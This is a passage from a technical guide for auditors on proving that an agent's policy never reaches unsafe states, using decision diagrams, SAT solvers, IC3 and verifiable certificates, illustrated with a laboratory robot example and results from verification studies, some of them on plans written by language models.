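A program does not have to build T_π as a single diagram. The image of a set under several actions is the union of its images under each one, so the program can keep the actions separate and join only the results:

image(S) = ⋁_a image_a(S ∧ π_a).

Here image_a uses only T_a. The program first selects the states in which the policy chooses a, then applies the action to them. This helps if the policy's choices depend on many variables, because the program never has to combine those variables with the next-state variables in advance.

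Splitting saves memory but can take longer, because every round needs many small images and unions. Torralba recommends merging as many actions as the available memory allows. Hölldobler and Störr's program merges actions until their joint diagram exceeds a preset size. In their tests, splitting reduced memory use for most problems but did not always make the search faster. They could solve one problem within their memory limit only by splitting.

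If many parts of a system change at once, the transition relation is instead a list of conditions joined by "and". A next state must satisfy every condition, so the program can't compute a separate image for each one. But it can use *early quantification*, which removes each current-state variable as soon as no remaining condition contains it.

Suppose a system has 100 yes/no variables in a row, and the next value of each depends on its own value and that of its right-hand neighbour. The condition for x1′ involves x1 and x2, the condition for x2′ involves x2 and x3, and so on. The program intersects S with the first condition and removes x1, which appears in no other condition. It then does the same with the second condition and x2, and continues along the row. Each step adds one new variable and removes an old one, so no diagram has more than 101 variables. Joining all the conditions first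 would produce a diagram with 200 variables.

Early quantification works less well if most conditions contain most variables, because the program has to keep the variables until near the end. The order in which it adds the conditions also matters. If it started from the right-hand end of the row, it could not remove x100 after the first step, because x100 would still appear in the condition for x99′.

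### Searching from the frontier or from the unsafe states

The basic procedure recomputes the successors of old states in every round. A program can avoid this by applying the transition relation only to the *frontier*, the states that were new in the last round. Torralba's version of the search subtracts all earlier states from each image and stops when no states are left.

The frontier has fewer states than R, but its diagram may be larger. After the robot's first round, the frontier contains only 001 and its diagram has three decision nodes, while R contains 000 and 001 and its diagram has two. Adding old states to the frontier does not change the result, so the program can use any set that contains the frontier and lies within R. Edelkamp and Helmert's planner uses an operation that looks for such a set with a small diagram. Hölldobler and Störr saw only moderate gains from this technique,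 since simplifying the diagrams also takes time.

An auditor can also search backwards, starting with the unsafe states and adding pre-images until nothing changes. The policy is safe if the final set contains no starting state. Under the robot's original policy, the only state that leads to 011 is 011 itself, so the first pre-image adds nothing and the search ends after one round instead of five. The result also covers more starting states, because it shows that the robot is safe if it starts in any state except 011.

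A backward search can waste effort on states that never occur. If a model has a separate yes/no variable for each room, the search may include states in which the robot is in two rooms at once. To prevent this, Torralba works out beforehand which facts can never be true together, stores these combinations in a diagram and removes states containing them from the search. An auditor should ask how the program established that the combinations are impossible, because removing a state that does occur could hide a violation.

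A completed search in either direction answers the question. An auditor who doesn't know which will be easier can run both and use the result of whichever finishes first.

### Fewer states can need more nodes

Planners often save work with a *heuristic*, an estimate of how far each state is from the goal. They explore promising states first and may never reach the others. An auditor looking for a violation could use an estimate of the distance to the unsafe set in the same way. If a program handles states one by one, a heuristic that meets a standard consistency condition cannot increase the number of states it processes, apart from the effect of ties.

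Speck, Geißer and Mattmüller (2020) show in *When Perfect Is Not Good Enough* that there is no such guarantee for decision diagrams, because even a perfect heuristic, which gives the exact distance to the goal, can make the diagrams exponentially larger. In their example, an agent sets 2n yes/no variables one after another, choosing each value freely. It can then reach the goal if v_i and v_(n+i) are both 1 for some i.

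Without a heuristic, the last set before the goal contains every combination of these values, so its diagram does not test them at all. The perfect heuristic discards the combinations from which the agent cannot reach the goal and leaves

(v1 and v_(n+1)) or (v2 and v_(n+2)) or … or (vn and v_(2n)).

This is the function for the automatic doors. Testing v1 to v_(2n) in that order is a bad ordering for this function and makes the diagram grow exponentially. For n = 20, the diagram for the last set has 42 decision nodes without the heuristic, all for variables that track the agent's progress, and more than two million with it. A different ordering would keep both diagrams small, but Speck and colleagues state their result for a given ordering. They also construct tasks in which the perfect heuristic makes the diagrams exponentially smaller.

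In their experiments on 35 kinds of planning problem, the perfect heuristic almost always helped. In forward search, it reduced the total size of the diagrams the program had to process to a geometric mean of 13% of the size without a heuristic. But a planner with a perfect heuristic would hardly need to search. When the heuristic estimated half the true distance, the total was 14% larger than without a heuristic. The effect ranged from a 200-fold reduction for one kind of problem to a fivefold increase for another. These figures exclude the computation needed for the heuristic itself. Speck and colleagues report that the leading symbolic planners at the time searched from both ends without a heuristic.

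An auditor who wants the complete reachable set can't skip any states, but may run into the same effect when choosing the starting states, because limiting them to realistic situations can require a complicated condition with a large diagram. As with Connect Four's stopping rule, it can be worth dropping the condition and trying to prove safety for a larger, simpler set of starting states.

### From circuits to planners

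The method came from circuit verification. Burch and colleagues recount that in 1989 Coudert, Berthet and Madre used decision diagrams to explore the joint states of two circuits and show that the circuits were equivalent. That year, Bose and Fisher applied the diagrams to a wider range of properties, but only for circuits whose parts all change in step.

Burch, Clarke, McMillan, Dill and Hwang brought these methods together. They expressed each verification problem as a formula in the *mu-calculus*, a logic that can define a set as the smallest solution of an equation. The reachable set, for example, is the smallest set R that satisfies

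R = (starting states) or image(R).

One algorithm could then evaluate all such formulas with decision diagrams. The work first appeared at a conference in 1990, and the paper won the conference's Test-of-Time Award in 2010. Refinements soon made it possible to check models with more than 10^120 states. *BDD-Based Symbolic Model Checking* describes how researchers later extended the method from hardware to software.

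Planning researchers adopted it in the late 1990s. Hölldobler and Störr cite 1997 work by Cimatti and colleagues as an early example. They tested their own planner on problems from a 1998 planning competition, including Gripper. Only one competitor had solved all the Gripper problems, and its plans were longer than necessary because they used only one of the robot's two grippers. Hölldobler and Störr's planner found the shortest plan for every Gripper problem. On some other kinds of problem, it did no better than existing planners.

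An auditor can use a symbolic planner as a safety checker by making the unsafe states its goal and allowing only the actions that the policy chooses. If the planner proves that no plan exists, the policy is safe. Planning benchmarks are a poor guide to how long this will take, because the planner must complete its search to prove that no plan exists.

Most such programs use an existing software package for the diagrams. In 2019, Torralba listed CUDD, BuDDy, CacBDD, CAL and Sylvan for C or C++, and JDD and BeeDeeDee for Java. He saw no clear winner, although CUDD, BuDDy and CacBDD had done well in a model-checking comparison. An auditor can repeat a check with a second package and compare the number of reachable states, which does not depend on the package or the variable ordering.

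## Agents that face chance, see only part of the state or replan

In the laboratory robot's table, every action has exactly one outcome. If the gripper can slip, "take" leads from 101 either to 111 or back to 101. The transition relation then contains both (101, 111) and (101, 101), and the image of a set of states contains every possible next state. The fixed-point search works as before, and for this robot it finds the same five states.

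Planning researchers distinguish three kinds of plan for actions with several possible outcomes. Jensen (2003) develops algorithms for all three in *Efficient BDD-Based Planning for Non-Deterministic, Fault-Tolerant, and Adversarial Domains*. Here the robot's goal is 110, meaning that it is in the lab with the vial and the door is closed.

- A *weak* plan can reach the goal if the outcomes are favourable. The fixed sequence "open, enter, take, close" is weak, because after a slip the robot shuts itself in the lab without a vial.
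- A *strong cyclic* plan never leads to a state from which it can no longer reach the goal. The robot's policy is strong cyclic, because it chooses "take" again after every slip.
- A *strong* plan reaches the goal within a limited number of steps, whatever the outcomes. The robot's policy is strong only if the gripper is reliable, since otherwise it could slip forever.

None of these plans is necessarily safe. Suppose the model now includes the person who can bump the robot out of the lab, so 111 leads either to 110 or to the unsafe state 011. A developer then makes the robot re-enter the lab whenever it is in 011. This policy is strong cyclic because the robot can always go back in and close the door. But it is unsafe because the robot can pass through 011.

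A safety check therefore has to follow every outcome, while a planner that wants a weak plan needs only one good one. The difference matters most in a backward search. The ordinary pre-image of a set Q contains the states from which *some* outcome leads into Q. Planners that want strong plans use the *strong pre-image*, which contains the states where the policy's action is possible and *every* outcome leads into Q:

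(∀x′. T_π(x, x′) → Q(x′)) ∧ (∃x′. T_π(x, x′)).

The symbol ∀ means "for all values", and a program removes a variable this way by computing "f0 and f1" instead of "f0 or f1". With the bump in the model, the strong pre-image of the unsafe set leaves out 111, because 111 can also lead to 110. An auditor who used it by mistake would miss the violation. The following tests assume that a run stops when it reaches the goal:

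| Claim about the policy | Test |
|---|---|
| Safe | the reachable set contains no unsafe state |
| Weak | repeated pre-images of the goal cover all starting states |
| Strong cyclic | repeated pre-images of the goal cover the whole reachable set |
| Strong | repeated strong pre-images of the goal cover all starting states |

Some outcomes are rare faults, and an auditor may not want to fail an agent because it can't withstand ten of them in a row. Jensen notes that earlier kinds of plan either accounted for every combination of faults or were too weak, and proposes plans that withstand a limited number. An auditor can check whether a plan does so by adding a fault counter to the state and allowing a fault only while the counter is below the limit. The original robot is safe only when the limit is zero bumps.

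Jensen also warns that a plan may never reach its goal if the environment is hostile and well informed. For example, someone could bump the robot out of the lab every time it picks up the vial. Such hostility doesn't change a verdict of "safe", as long as the model includes everything the opponent can do, because the check covers every outcome.

### Acting on a set of possible states

When an agent can't see its whole state, planners represent what it knows as a *belief state*, the set of all states the agent considers possible. In *conformant planning*, the agent receives no information while it acts, so it needs a fixed sequence of actions that works from every starting state and for every outcome. Cimatti and Roveri solve this problem with decision diagrams in *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*.

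In their bomb example, the bomb is in one of two packages, and dunking the right package in the toilet defuses it. Dunking either package may clog the toilet, and the agent can't dunk anything while it is clogged. Three yes/no variables describe the situation, which gives eight states. The agent doesn't know where the bomb is or whether the toilet is clogged, but this plan works anyway:

| Action | What the agent knows afterwards | Possible states |
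|---|---|---|
| (start) | not defused | 4 |
| flush | not defused, not clogged | 2 |
| dunk package 1 | defused exactly if the bomb was in package 1 | 4 |
| flush | the same, and not clogged | 2 |
| dunk package 2 | defused | 4 |
| flush | defused, not clogged | 2 |

Each row is a set of states, so a BDD can store it, and a program can recognise a repeated belief state by comparing two addresses. But there can be many belief states, since even eight states have 2^8 − 1 = 255 non-empty sets. A program could treat each belief state as one state of a larger system, but it would need a separate yes/no variable for every original state. Cimatti and Roveri call this impractical even for very small problems.

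Their planner instead builds belief states only as the search encounters them. It starts with the goal and computes strong pre-images, one action at a time. For the bomb problem, it produces only eight of the 255 belief states before it finds one that contains all the starting states. A single diagram holds all the plans of a given length. It tests the variables for a plan's actions before the state variables, so each plan leads to a node that represents its belief state. If that node is already in a table of earlier belief states, the planner drops the plan.

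They tested the planner on computers running at about 300 megahertz. These times exclude building the transition relation, which took at most a couple of minutes:

| Problem | Plan length | Different belief states | Repeats found | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 packages, dunking always clogs the toilet | 31 | 131,070 | 921,355 | 99 s |
| 16 packages, dunking may clog the toilet | 31 | 131,070 | 921,355 | 98 s |
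| Ring of 10 rooms, robot must lock all windows | 29 | 59,048 | 177,144 | 107 s |
| The same, but wind can move unlocked windows | 29 | 1,535 | 4,606 | 2 s |
| 20 good eggs in a bowl, no way to detect bad ones | no plan exists | 83 | 170 | 0.4 s |

More uncertainty did not make these problems harder. Making the clogging unpredictable had almost no effect on the solving time. Adding wind made the ring problem, which has 590,490 possible starting states, about 50 times faster to solve, because the search reached far fewer different belief states. Another planner, GPT (unrelated to the language models), stored each belief state separately. It took 351 seconds on the first problem and ran out of memory on a ring of only nine rooms.

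The diagrams compress each belief state but can't reduce the number of belief states, which roughly doubles with each additional package in the package problems.

Checking a given plan is much easier than finding one. If the plan is a fixed sequence, the auditor computes one image per action, as in the table for the bomb. The auditor should also test that each action is possible in every state of the current belief state. Cimatti and Roveri reject plans that fail this test as "reckless", and give the example of starting to repair an electrical device without being sure that the power is off.

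An agent with sensors takes more work, because its next action depends on what it observes. If B is the current belief state, a the action and O the set of states that fit the observation, the next belief state is

B′ = image_a(B) ∧ O.

Each possible observation gives a different B′, and the auditor has to follow them all. If the agent updates its beliefs in this way with an accurate world model, every state in B′ can occur, so the auditor only needs to check each belief state against the unsafe set.

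However, the agent's own model may be wrong. A robot whose model leaves out bumps would still believe it was in the lab after someone pushed it out, unless it had a sensor that detected the move. The auditor then has to search over pairs of a real state and a belief state, because the robot chooses its actions from its belief state but what happens next depends on the real state.

### Putting numbers on the outcomes

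An auditor may be willing to accept a small probability of reaching an unsafe state. A *Markov decision process* is a world model that gives a probability for each outcome of each action. Once the policy is fixed, the probability p(s) of ever reaching an unsafe state from s is 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise

p(s) = Σ P_π(s, s′) × p(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′, and P_π(s, s′) is the probability that the policy's action leads from s to s′. States that can't lead to an unsafe state get 0.

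Suppose the gripper slips in 20% of attempts and someone bumps the robot in 10% of cases before it can close the door. Then p(111) is 0.1. From 101, p(101) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × p(101), which also gives 0.1, so retrying the grip adds no risk. Repeating the whole task does add risk, and over 20 vials the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

A program can also approximate these values by starting with 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others, then applying the equation repeatedly. For state 101 this gives 0, 0.08, 0.096, 0.0992 and so on. Unlike a search for reachable states, this process may never reach an exact answer. If the program stops early, it underestimates the danger, so an auditor should ask how the developer bounded the error.

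Multi-terminal diagrams, whose end points are numbers, can store the probabilities and the values. The diagram for an action tests the current and next-state variables and ends in a transition probability. To apply the equation, the program multiplies this diagram by the one for p and removes each next-state variable by adding f0 and f1, where an image computation would use "f0 or f1". This is efficient if many states share a value, but each round can create new numbers and so new end points.

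Feng and Hansen (2002), in *Symbolic Heuristic Search for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, used such diagrams to find policies with the highest expected reward. Their program works only on states that a good policy might reach from the given start, and sets the values of all others to zero, which makes the diagrams simpler. On an artificial problem with 2^30 states, it took 352 seconds, while SPUDD, an earlier program that computes values for every state, took 11,170. Its final diagram had 3,522 nodes and 439 end points, while SPUDD's had 25,839 and 6,434.

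A version of the same search that listed states one by one could not solve this problem. But on a factory problem with 2^35 states, the one-by-one version took 9 seconds, while the version with diagrams took 793 seconds. Only 2,386 of those states were reachable from a typical start, so there was little for the diagrams to compress.

Finding reachable states took only 7 of the 352 seconds, and the rest went into computing values. For that step, Feng and Hansen replace every non-zero probability with "yes", because images are faster to compute on BDDs. A proof that the agent can *never* reach an unsafe state is therefore usually cheaper than an estimate of how likely it is. It also doesn't depend on the exact probabilities, only on which outcomes are possible. (Wrong probabilities are a common problem with learned models.)

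Probabilities also make the guarantee of a strong cyclic plan more precise. Feng and Hansen compare such plans to policies that reach the goal with probability one. The robot may fail to grip the vial many times in a row, but with a 20% chance of slipping on each attempt, the probability that it never succeeds is zero.

### Agents that make new plans

Many agents make a new plan when something unexpected happens. An auditor therefore can't rely on checking one plan in advance, because the agent may later replace it.

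The simplest solution is to have the model allow every action possible in each state. If no unsafe state is reachable, the agent is safe whatever its planner decides. The laboratory robot fails this test because nothing stops it from leaving with the vial, although a sensible planner might never choose to do that. The test can also require much more computation. In Feng and Hansen's largest problem, an average of 17 billion states were reachable from a starting state if the agent could take any action, but an optimal policy visited only about 96,000 of them.

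Alternatively, the auditor can model the planner itself. This is straightforward if the planner always starts from the current state and returns the same plan for the same state, because the agent's rule "make a plan and carry out its first action" is then an ordinary policy.

If the agent keeps its plan until something goes wrong, the rest of the plan becomes part of the state, because two robots in the same place with different plans will do different things. The laboratory robot has six actions, counting "do nothing", so each step of a stored plan takes three bits, which leaves two unused codes, one of which can mark the end of the plan. A plan of up to ten steps adds 30 bits to the original three, raising the number of possible states from eight to about 8.6 billion. A planner with a time limit or random choices may return different plans for the same state, in which case the model must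 include every plan it could return.

An auditor can often avoid both problems by checking a rule that limits the planner. Suppose a separate program blocks "leave" whenever the robot is holding a vial. If the robot may take any other possible action, the reachable set is "r or (not h)", which contains six states but excludes 011. The robot therefore also obeys the stricter rule never to be outside with a vial, even if the door is closed. The proof covers every plan the robot could make, and the auditor doesn't need to know anything about the planner. However, it assumes the blocking program works and doesn't cover events such as the bump, which no rule about the robot's actions can prevent.

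### Plans written by language models

Large language models often write their plans in ordinary language, so a model checker can't read them directly. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had a language model translate such plans into input for NuSMV, a model checker. The translation has four parts:

1. Each fact about an object becomes a yes/no variable.
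2. The described starting situation sets the initial values.
3. Each action becomes a rule that changes some variables if its preconditions hold.
4. A "stage" variable keeps track of the position in the plan, so that the actions happen in order.

The language model also writes the property to check, which in these experiments was that the plan eventually reaches its goal. Ramani and colleagues used a simplified version of PlanBench, a collection of planning problems with known answers, and compared the method with simply asking the language model whether the plan was valid:

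| Model and method | No usable translation | Correct verdicts among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with model checker | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5, with model checker | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | – | 80.4% |
| GPT-5, asked directly | – | 99.6% |

GPT-5 with the model checker was right about 89% of the time, counting failed translations as wrong answers. Of the plans it accepted, 99.4% were valid, but it rejected about 7% of the valid plans. Without the model checker, both language models did better, and GPT-5 took a third of the time.

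Direct answers lack formal guarantees, as Ramani and colleagues argue, but the model checker's guarantee applies only to the translated model. They report that some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) also points out that nobody had verified whether these translations meant the same as the plans. An auditor can reduce this risk by using a world model that people have written and reviewed, and taking only the sequence of actions from the language model.

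*VeriPlan* (2025), a planning tool for ordinary users, lets them review the rules that a plan must follow and decide how strict the rules should be. The tool translates a language model's plan into a formal model, checks every state of the plan against the rules, and reports any broken rules to the language model so that it can try again.

Both methods check only the written plan, so their results don't cover an agent that later departs from it or writes a new one after a tool fails. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* says that agents in realistic deployments mostly generate their plans during operation, and that static analysis of a workflow fixed in advance can't verify those plans. It adds that exhaustive checks of translated plans become intractable as the plans get longer and use a larger vocabulary.

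*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool that checks the choices of a language model acting as an agent. The tool starts from a hand-written Markov decision process. It describes the current state to the language model in words, asks for an action, and adds the possible next states to a list. It repeats this for every new state until none are left, then passes the resulting system to Storm, a model checker that computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state. In one test problem, the language model steers across a frozen lake with holes in the ice, and each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time.

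The verification result applies to the language model together with the programs that write its prompt and interpret its answer. Changing a sentence in the prompt could change the policy, which would then need to be checked again. The tests used small open models that can run on a local machine, and these generally did worse than policies trained by reinforcement learning.

The method also has to query the policy separately for every state, which loses the main advantage of decision diagrams. At one second per query, a million states would take more than 11 days. A BDD would help only if the policy were also available as a diagram or in some other form that a program can analyse.

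Gross and colleagues fix the random seeds, so that the same question always gets the same answer, and assume that the language model has no memory of earlier steps. Later work, such as *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), also uses only deterministic, memoryless policies. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross et al. (2026) justify this choice by noting that such policies are enough to achieve the best possible probability of reaching a goal.

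That is a good reason to design an agent without memory, but it doesn't help an auditor whose agent has memory. Many language-model agents act on a record of their earlier steps, so the record is part of the state. A record of only 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5000 possible values. For such agents, it is more realistic to check a rule that a separate program enforces on their actions, as with the blocked "leave".

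### Policies that people can read

An auditor may also want to read a policy, to see why it chooses an action or to spot a strange rule. A multi-terminal diagram can help, because it can represent the policy as a function from states to actions, with the actions at its end points. But a diagram that tests single bits is hard to understand, because even a simple condition such as "the temperature is at most 19" takes several tests, none of which means much by itself.

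Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, use whole conditions as the tests. They first learn a *decision tree* for the policy, which tests conditions like the one about the temperature but never merges equal parts. They then treat each condition as a yes/no variable, build an ordinary decision diagram, and improve the variable ordering by sifting. Next, they remove contradictory paths, such as one on which the temperature is at most 19 but not at most 20. Finally, they simplify the diagram by allowing any action in states that the original policy doesn't cover.

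They compared the three forms on 25 policies. On average (using the geometric mean), the *predicate decision diagrams* were 77% smaller than the bit-level diagrams and 16% smaller than the trees. The results varied widely, as this selection shows:

| Policy | States | Nodes, bit-level diagram | Nodes, decision tree | Nodes, predicate diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| firewire_abst | 610 | 51 | 12 | 12 |
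| blocksworld.5 | 1,124 | 4,043 | 617 | 796 |
| 10rooms | 26,244 | 1,102 | 8,648 | 344 |
| cruise-latest | 295,615 | 2,115 | 493 | 476 |
| pnueli-zuck.5 | 303,427 | 59,217 | 85,685 | 72,192 |
| traffic_30m | 16,639,662 | 4,522 | 6,286 | 2,350 |

A person could read the 12-node diagram in a few minutes but would never finish the one with 72,192 nodes. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that smaller diagrams are easier to understand, but their experiments measured size and did not test how well people understood the diagrams.

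Two predicate diagrams can look different and still describe the same policy, because their conditions can depend on each other. For example, any temperature above 20 is also above 19. An auditor therefore can't always check whether two versions of a policy are the same by comparing memory addresses, as they could with BDDs.

Some of the policies allow several actions in a state. An auditor has to follow each permitted action, just as they have to follow each possible outcome when outcomes are uncertain.

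The last simplification step can change what has been proved. With the ordering r, h, d, the laboratory robot's policy has a diagram with six decision nodes. The robot never visits 010, 011 or 100 from its usual start, so a program may choose any actions there. This reduces the diagram to four nodes:

- Outside the lab, open the door if it is closed and enter if it is open.
- In the lab without a vial, take one.
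- In the lab with a vial, close the door if it is open and otherwise do nothing.

The simplified policy is much easier to read than the original table, and the robot is still safe if it starts in 000. But the original policy was also safe from 010, where the robot is outside with a vial and the door is closed, because it did nothing there. The simplified policy opens the door, which leads straight to the unsafe state. If the simplified diagram will control the robot, the auditor should repeat the safety check on that diagram from every starting state the verdict is meant to cover.

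## Solver-based checks and certificates an outsider can verify

An auditor can show that a policy is safe by using a larger set of states in place of the exact reachable set, as long as no run can leave the larger set and it contains no unsafe state. The larger set can be much easier to describe, and an outsider can check it without repeating the search that found it.

### Proving safety with a larger set

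An *inductive invariant* is a set that contains the starting states and that no step can leave. To prove safety with a set S, an auditor checks three conditions:

1. S contains every starting state.
2. Every step from a state in S leads to a state in S.
3. S contains no unsafe state.

Every run then starts in S and stays there, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

For the laboratory robot, the set "r or (not h)" meets all three conditions. It contains every state except 010 and 011, the two in which the robot is outside with a vial. The starting state 000 is in the set and the unsafe state 011 is not. Under the original policy, 000, 001, 101 and 111 each lead to another state in the set, while 100 and 110 lead to themselves. The set has six states, one more than the exact reachable set, but its diagram has two decision nodes instead of four.

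The saving can be far larger. When a robot rearranges n boxes on a shelf by swapping neighbours, the diagram for the reachable set grows exponentially with n. If the auditor only wants to know that two boxes never share a place, the set "every place holds exactly one box" is enough, because a swap cannot change how many boxes a place holds. A diagram for this set that tests the places one after another needs 2n − 1 nodes per place, or 3,160 nodes in total for 40 boxes.

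Checking an invariant's second condition also involves only single steps of the agent, however long its runs are. By contrast, a search for the reachable set of an agent with a 20-bit counter can take more than a million rounds.

If a candidate set fails the second condition, the policy may still be safe, because another set might work. A safe policy's reachable set is always suitable, but the hard part is finding a suitable set small enough to write down.

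### Searching with a solver

Several methods search for violations or invariants without building the full reachable set. They use a *SAT solver*, a program that takes a Boolean formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none.

*Bounded model checking* looks for a violation after exactly k steps. It gives the solver the formula

Init(x0) ∧ T_π(x0, x1) ∧ … ∧ T_π(x_(k−1), x_k) ∧ U(x_k),

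where Init is true for the starting states, U is true for the unsafe states, and x0 to x_k are separate copies of the state variables. Any solution is a complete run to an unsafe state. If the robot may take any possible action, there is no solution for k = 0 to 3, and for k = 4 the solver finds "open, enter, take, leave". With 100 variables and 50 steps, the formula has 5,100 variables, but the solver doesn't have to remove any of them or build a canonical form.

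If there is no solution for any k up to 50, the agent is safe for its first 50 steps. This is a complete proof if the agent always stops by then, as it would with a short fixed plan. Otherwise, a violation could still occur at step 51.

*k-induction* can prove safety for runs of any length. Suppose the robot follows the simplified policy, which opens the door in state 010 and so leads to 011. The set "all states except 011" is then not inductive, because 010 is in the set and leads out of it. But under this policy, no state leads to 010. The solver can therefore prove that the first two states of every run are safe and that two safe states in a row always lead to another safe state, which together cover every run. In this example k is 2, but some systems need a very large k, and the formula grows with k.

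*Property-directed reachability*, also known as IC3, builds an inductive invariant out of many small conditions. Aaron Bradley introduced it in 2011. Each condition is a *clause*, which joins variables or their negations with "or", as in "r or (not h)". IC3 keeps a sequence of sets F0, F1, F2 and so on, and stores each as a list of clauses. F0 contains the starting states. F_i contains every state that the system can reach within i steps, and possibly others. After ruling out a violation at the start or in the first step, IC3 works as follows:

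1. Ask the solver for a state in the newest set, F_k, that leads to an unsafe state in one step.
2. If there is one, look for a state in F_(k−1) that leads to it, then for a state in F_(k−2) that leads to that one, and so on. A chain that goes back to a starting state is a violation.
3. If the chain breaks off, add a clause that excludes the state where it broke off, along with as many similar states as the solver can rule out. Then return to step 1.
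4. When no state in F_k leads to an unsafe one, start F_(k+1) and copy into it every clause that still holds after another step. If F_k and F_(k+1) are equal, stop, because this set is an inductive invariant.

With the simplified policy, IC3 finds that 010 leads to 011 and that no state leads to 010. The robot can't have a vial after a single step, so for F1 IC3 might learn the clause "not h", which excludes every state with a vial. This clause does not carry over to F2, because F1 still contains 101, where the robot takes a vial, so for F2 IC3 learns the weaker clause "r or (not h)". No step can break this clause, so it carries over to F3, and IC3 stops with the same six-state set as before.

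### How solvers compare with decision diagrams

Solver-based programs now do very well on hardware. In the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition, each program had an hour, 16 processor cores and 120 gigabytes of memory for each of 330 circuits. Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)*, report that the winner, rIC3, which uses IC3, settled 274 of them, proving 175 safe and finding violations in 99.

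rIC3 also won the previous year. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares it with ABC, which had dominated this part of the competition since 2008. On the 2020 circuits, rIC3 solved 36 more than ABC and was faster on 247 of the 256 that both solved.

Neither report separates solvers from BDDs, so the rankings do not show how much each technique contributes to a program's success. Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *iSMC*. They built a model checker that uses only BDDs and ran it on circuits from the 2025 competition's liveness track, which asks whether something good eventually happens. It finished 53 within 15 minutes, while nuXmv, which has both kinds of engine, solved 220 of the track's 264 circuits. This comparison is very rough, because nuXmv had four times as long and almost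 four times as much memory. iSMC is also a prototype, and in a test of the two programs' BDD engines it took 5.84 times as long on average as NuSMV, an established program.

BDDs have an advantage when the auditor has several questions about the same agent. IC3 produces an invariant for one unsafe set, and a new unsafe set may require a new search. With a diagram of the exact reachable set, the auditor can check any number of unsafe sets, count the states and see what changed between two versions of a policy. The Model Checking Contest has a separate category for computing the state space (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026*, 2026). In 2017, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert still counted symbolic search among the strongest planning methods. An auditor with a single safety property should probably try a solver first, and use BDDs if the solver fails or if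 the exact set is of interest.

### Certificates that no plan exists

An auditor who uses a planner as a safety checker relies on its report that no plan reaches the unsafe set, but this report may be wrong. The organisers of a 2016 competition for proving tasks unsolvable had to penalise wrong answers to discourage guessing.

In *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017) had a planner produce a *certificate* to justify its verdict that a task is unsolvable. The core of the certificate is an inductive invariant that contains the starting state and no goal state. Such a set exists exactly when the task has no solution, so no solvable task has a certificate and, in principle, every unsolvable task does.

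In their planning language, a goal is a list of facts that must all be true. For the laboratory robot, the list would be "outside", "holding a vial" and "door open". If there are several kinds of unsafe state, a developer can add an action called "raise the alarm" that is possible in exactly those states and make the alarm the goal. Each action has only one outcome, but a developer can split an action whose outcome is uncertain into several, such as "take and succeed" and "take and slip". The planner can choose any of them, so a proof that no plan exists covers every outcome.

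Many kinds of planner already compute what a certificate needs:

- A forward search with BDDs ends with the reachable set, which is an inductive invariant.
- A backward search ends with all states from which the goal is reachable. The complement of this set is an inductive invariant.
- Some heuristics look for facts that can never become true. If no action can unlock a cabinet, for example, "the cabinet is locked" is an inductive invariant.
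- The heuristic h² looks for pairs of facts that can never be true together. "Outside" and "holding a vial" are such a pair under the robot's original policy, and the clause that rules them out is "r or (not h)".

The verifier checks the second condition one action at a time. It intersects S with the action's pairs of states and tests whether every next state is in S. It doesn't need to remove any variables, a step that often takes the most computation in a search.

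Eriksson and colleagues prove that this check takes polynomial time if S is a BDD or one of two restricted kinds of formula. Both kinds join clauses with "and". In a *2-CNF* formula, each clause has at most two variables or negated variables, and in a *Horn* formula, each has at most one variable that is not negated. The formula "r or (not h)" is both 2-CNF and Horn. However, the time depends on the size of the certificate, which may be very large.

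The best form depends on the planner. The pairs that h² finds always give a 2-CNF formula of reasonable size, but the BDD for all of them together can be exponentially large. Eriksson and colleagues therefore also allow certificates made of many separate sets. With h², each clause becomes its own small BDD, and the invariant is their intersection. To show that a step can't break a clause, the verifier needs at most one other clause at a time, so it never builds the large BDD.

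Researchers added certificates to the planner Fast Downward and tested it on 702 unsolvable tasks with two heuristics, h^max and merge-and-shrink. h^max ignores that actions can make facts false. Merge-and-shrink groups states to make the problem smaller.

| Heuristic | Proved unsolvable without certificates | Proved with a certificate | Certificate verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| h^max | 212 | 136 | 123 |
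| Merge-and-shrink | 223 | 191 | 155 |

The planner had 30 minutes per task and the verifier had four hours. With h^max, the auditor would get a verified certificate for 58% of the tasks that the ordinary planner could prove unsolvable, and with merge-and-shrink, for 70%. Neither program was highly optimised.

Hardware model checkers have since achieved much lower overheads, and in 2024 their competition made certificates mandatory. To show that a circuit is safe, a model checker must supply a second circuit and a property that is its inductive invariant. A verifier runs five checks with a SAT solver. Three show that the second circuit can reproduce every run of the original and that its property rules out all the original's unsafe states. The other two show that the property holds at the start and that no step breaks it.

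Froleyks and colleagues found that checking every certificate added 34% to rIC3's total time on the 248 circuits it solved. Across all programs, a certificate was on average 1.74 times as large as the circuit it described. In one extreme case, a program produced a certificate with more than seven million gates for a circuit with fewer than 2,000. The verifier still checked it within 900 seconds, 30% faster than the original search.

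The certificates also exposed many errors. In trials before the competition, every program produced some invalid certificates, and the organisers helped the developers find the bugs. In the competition itself, 44 of 1,536 certificates were invalid. In eight cases, a program gave an invalid run as proof of a violation in a circuit that other programs had proved safe. Preiner and colleagues report that nine of the 992 certificates for safe circuits were invalid in 2025. A verdict may still be correct if its certificate is invalid, but the certificate gives an auditor no reason to believe the verdict.

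### Recording the proof as the program runs

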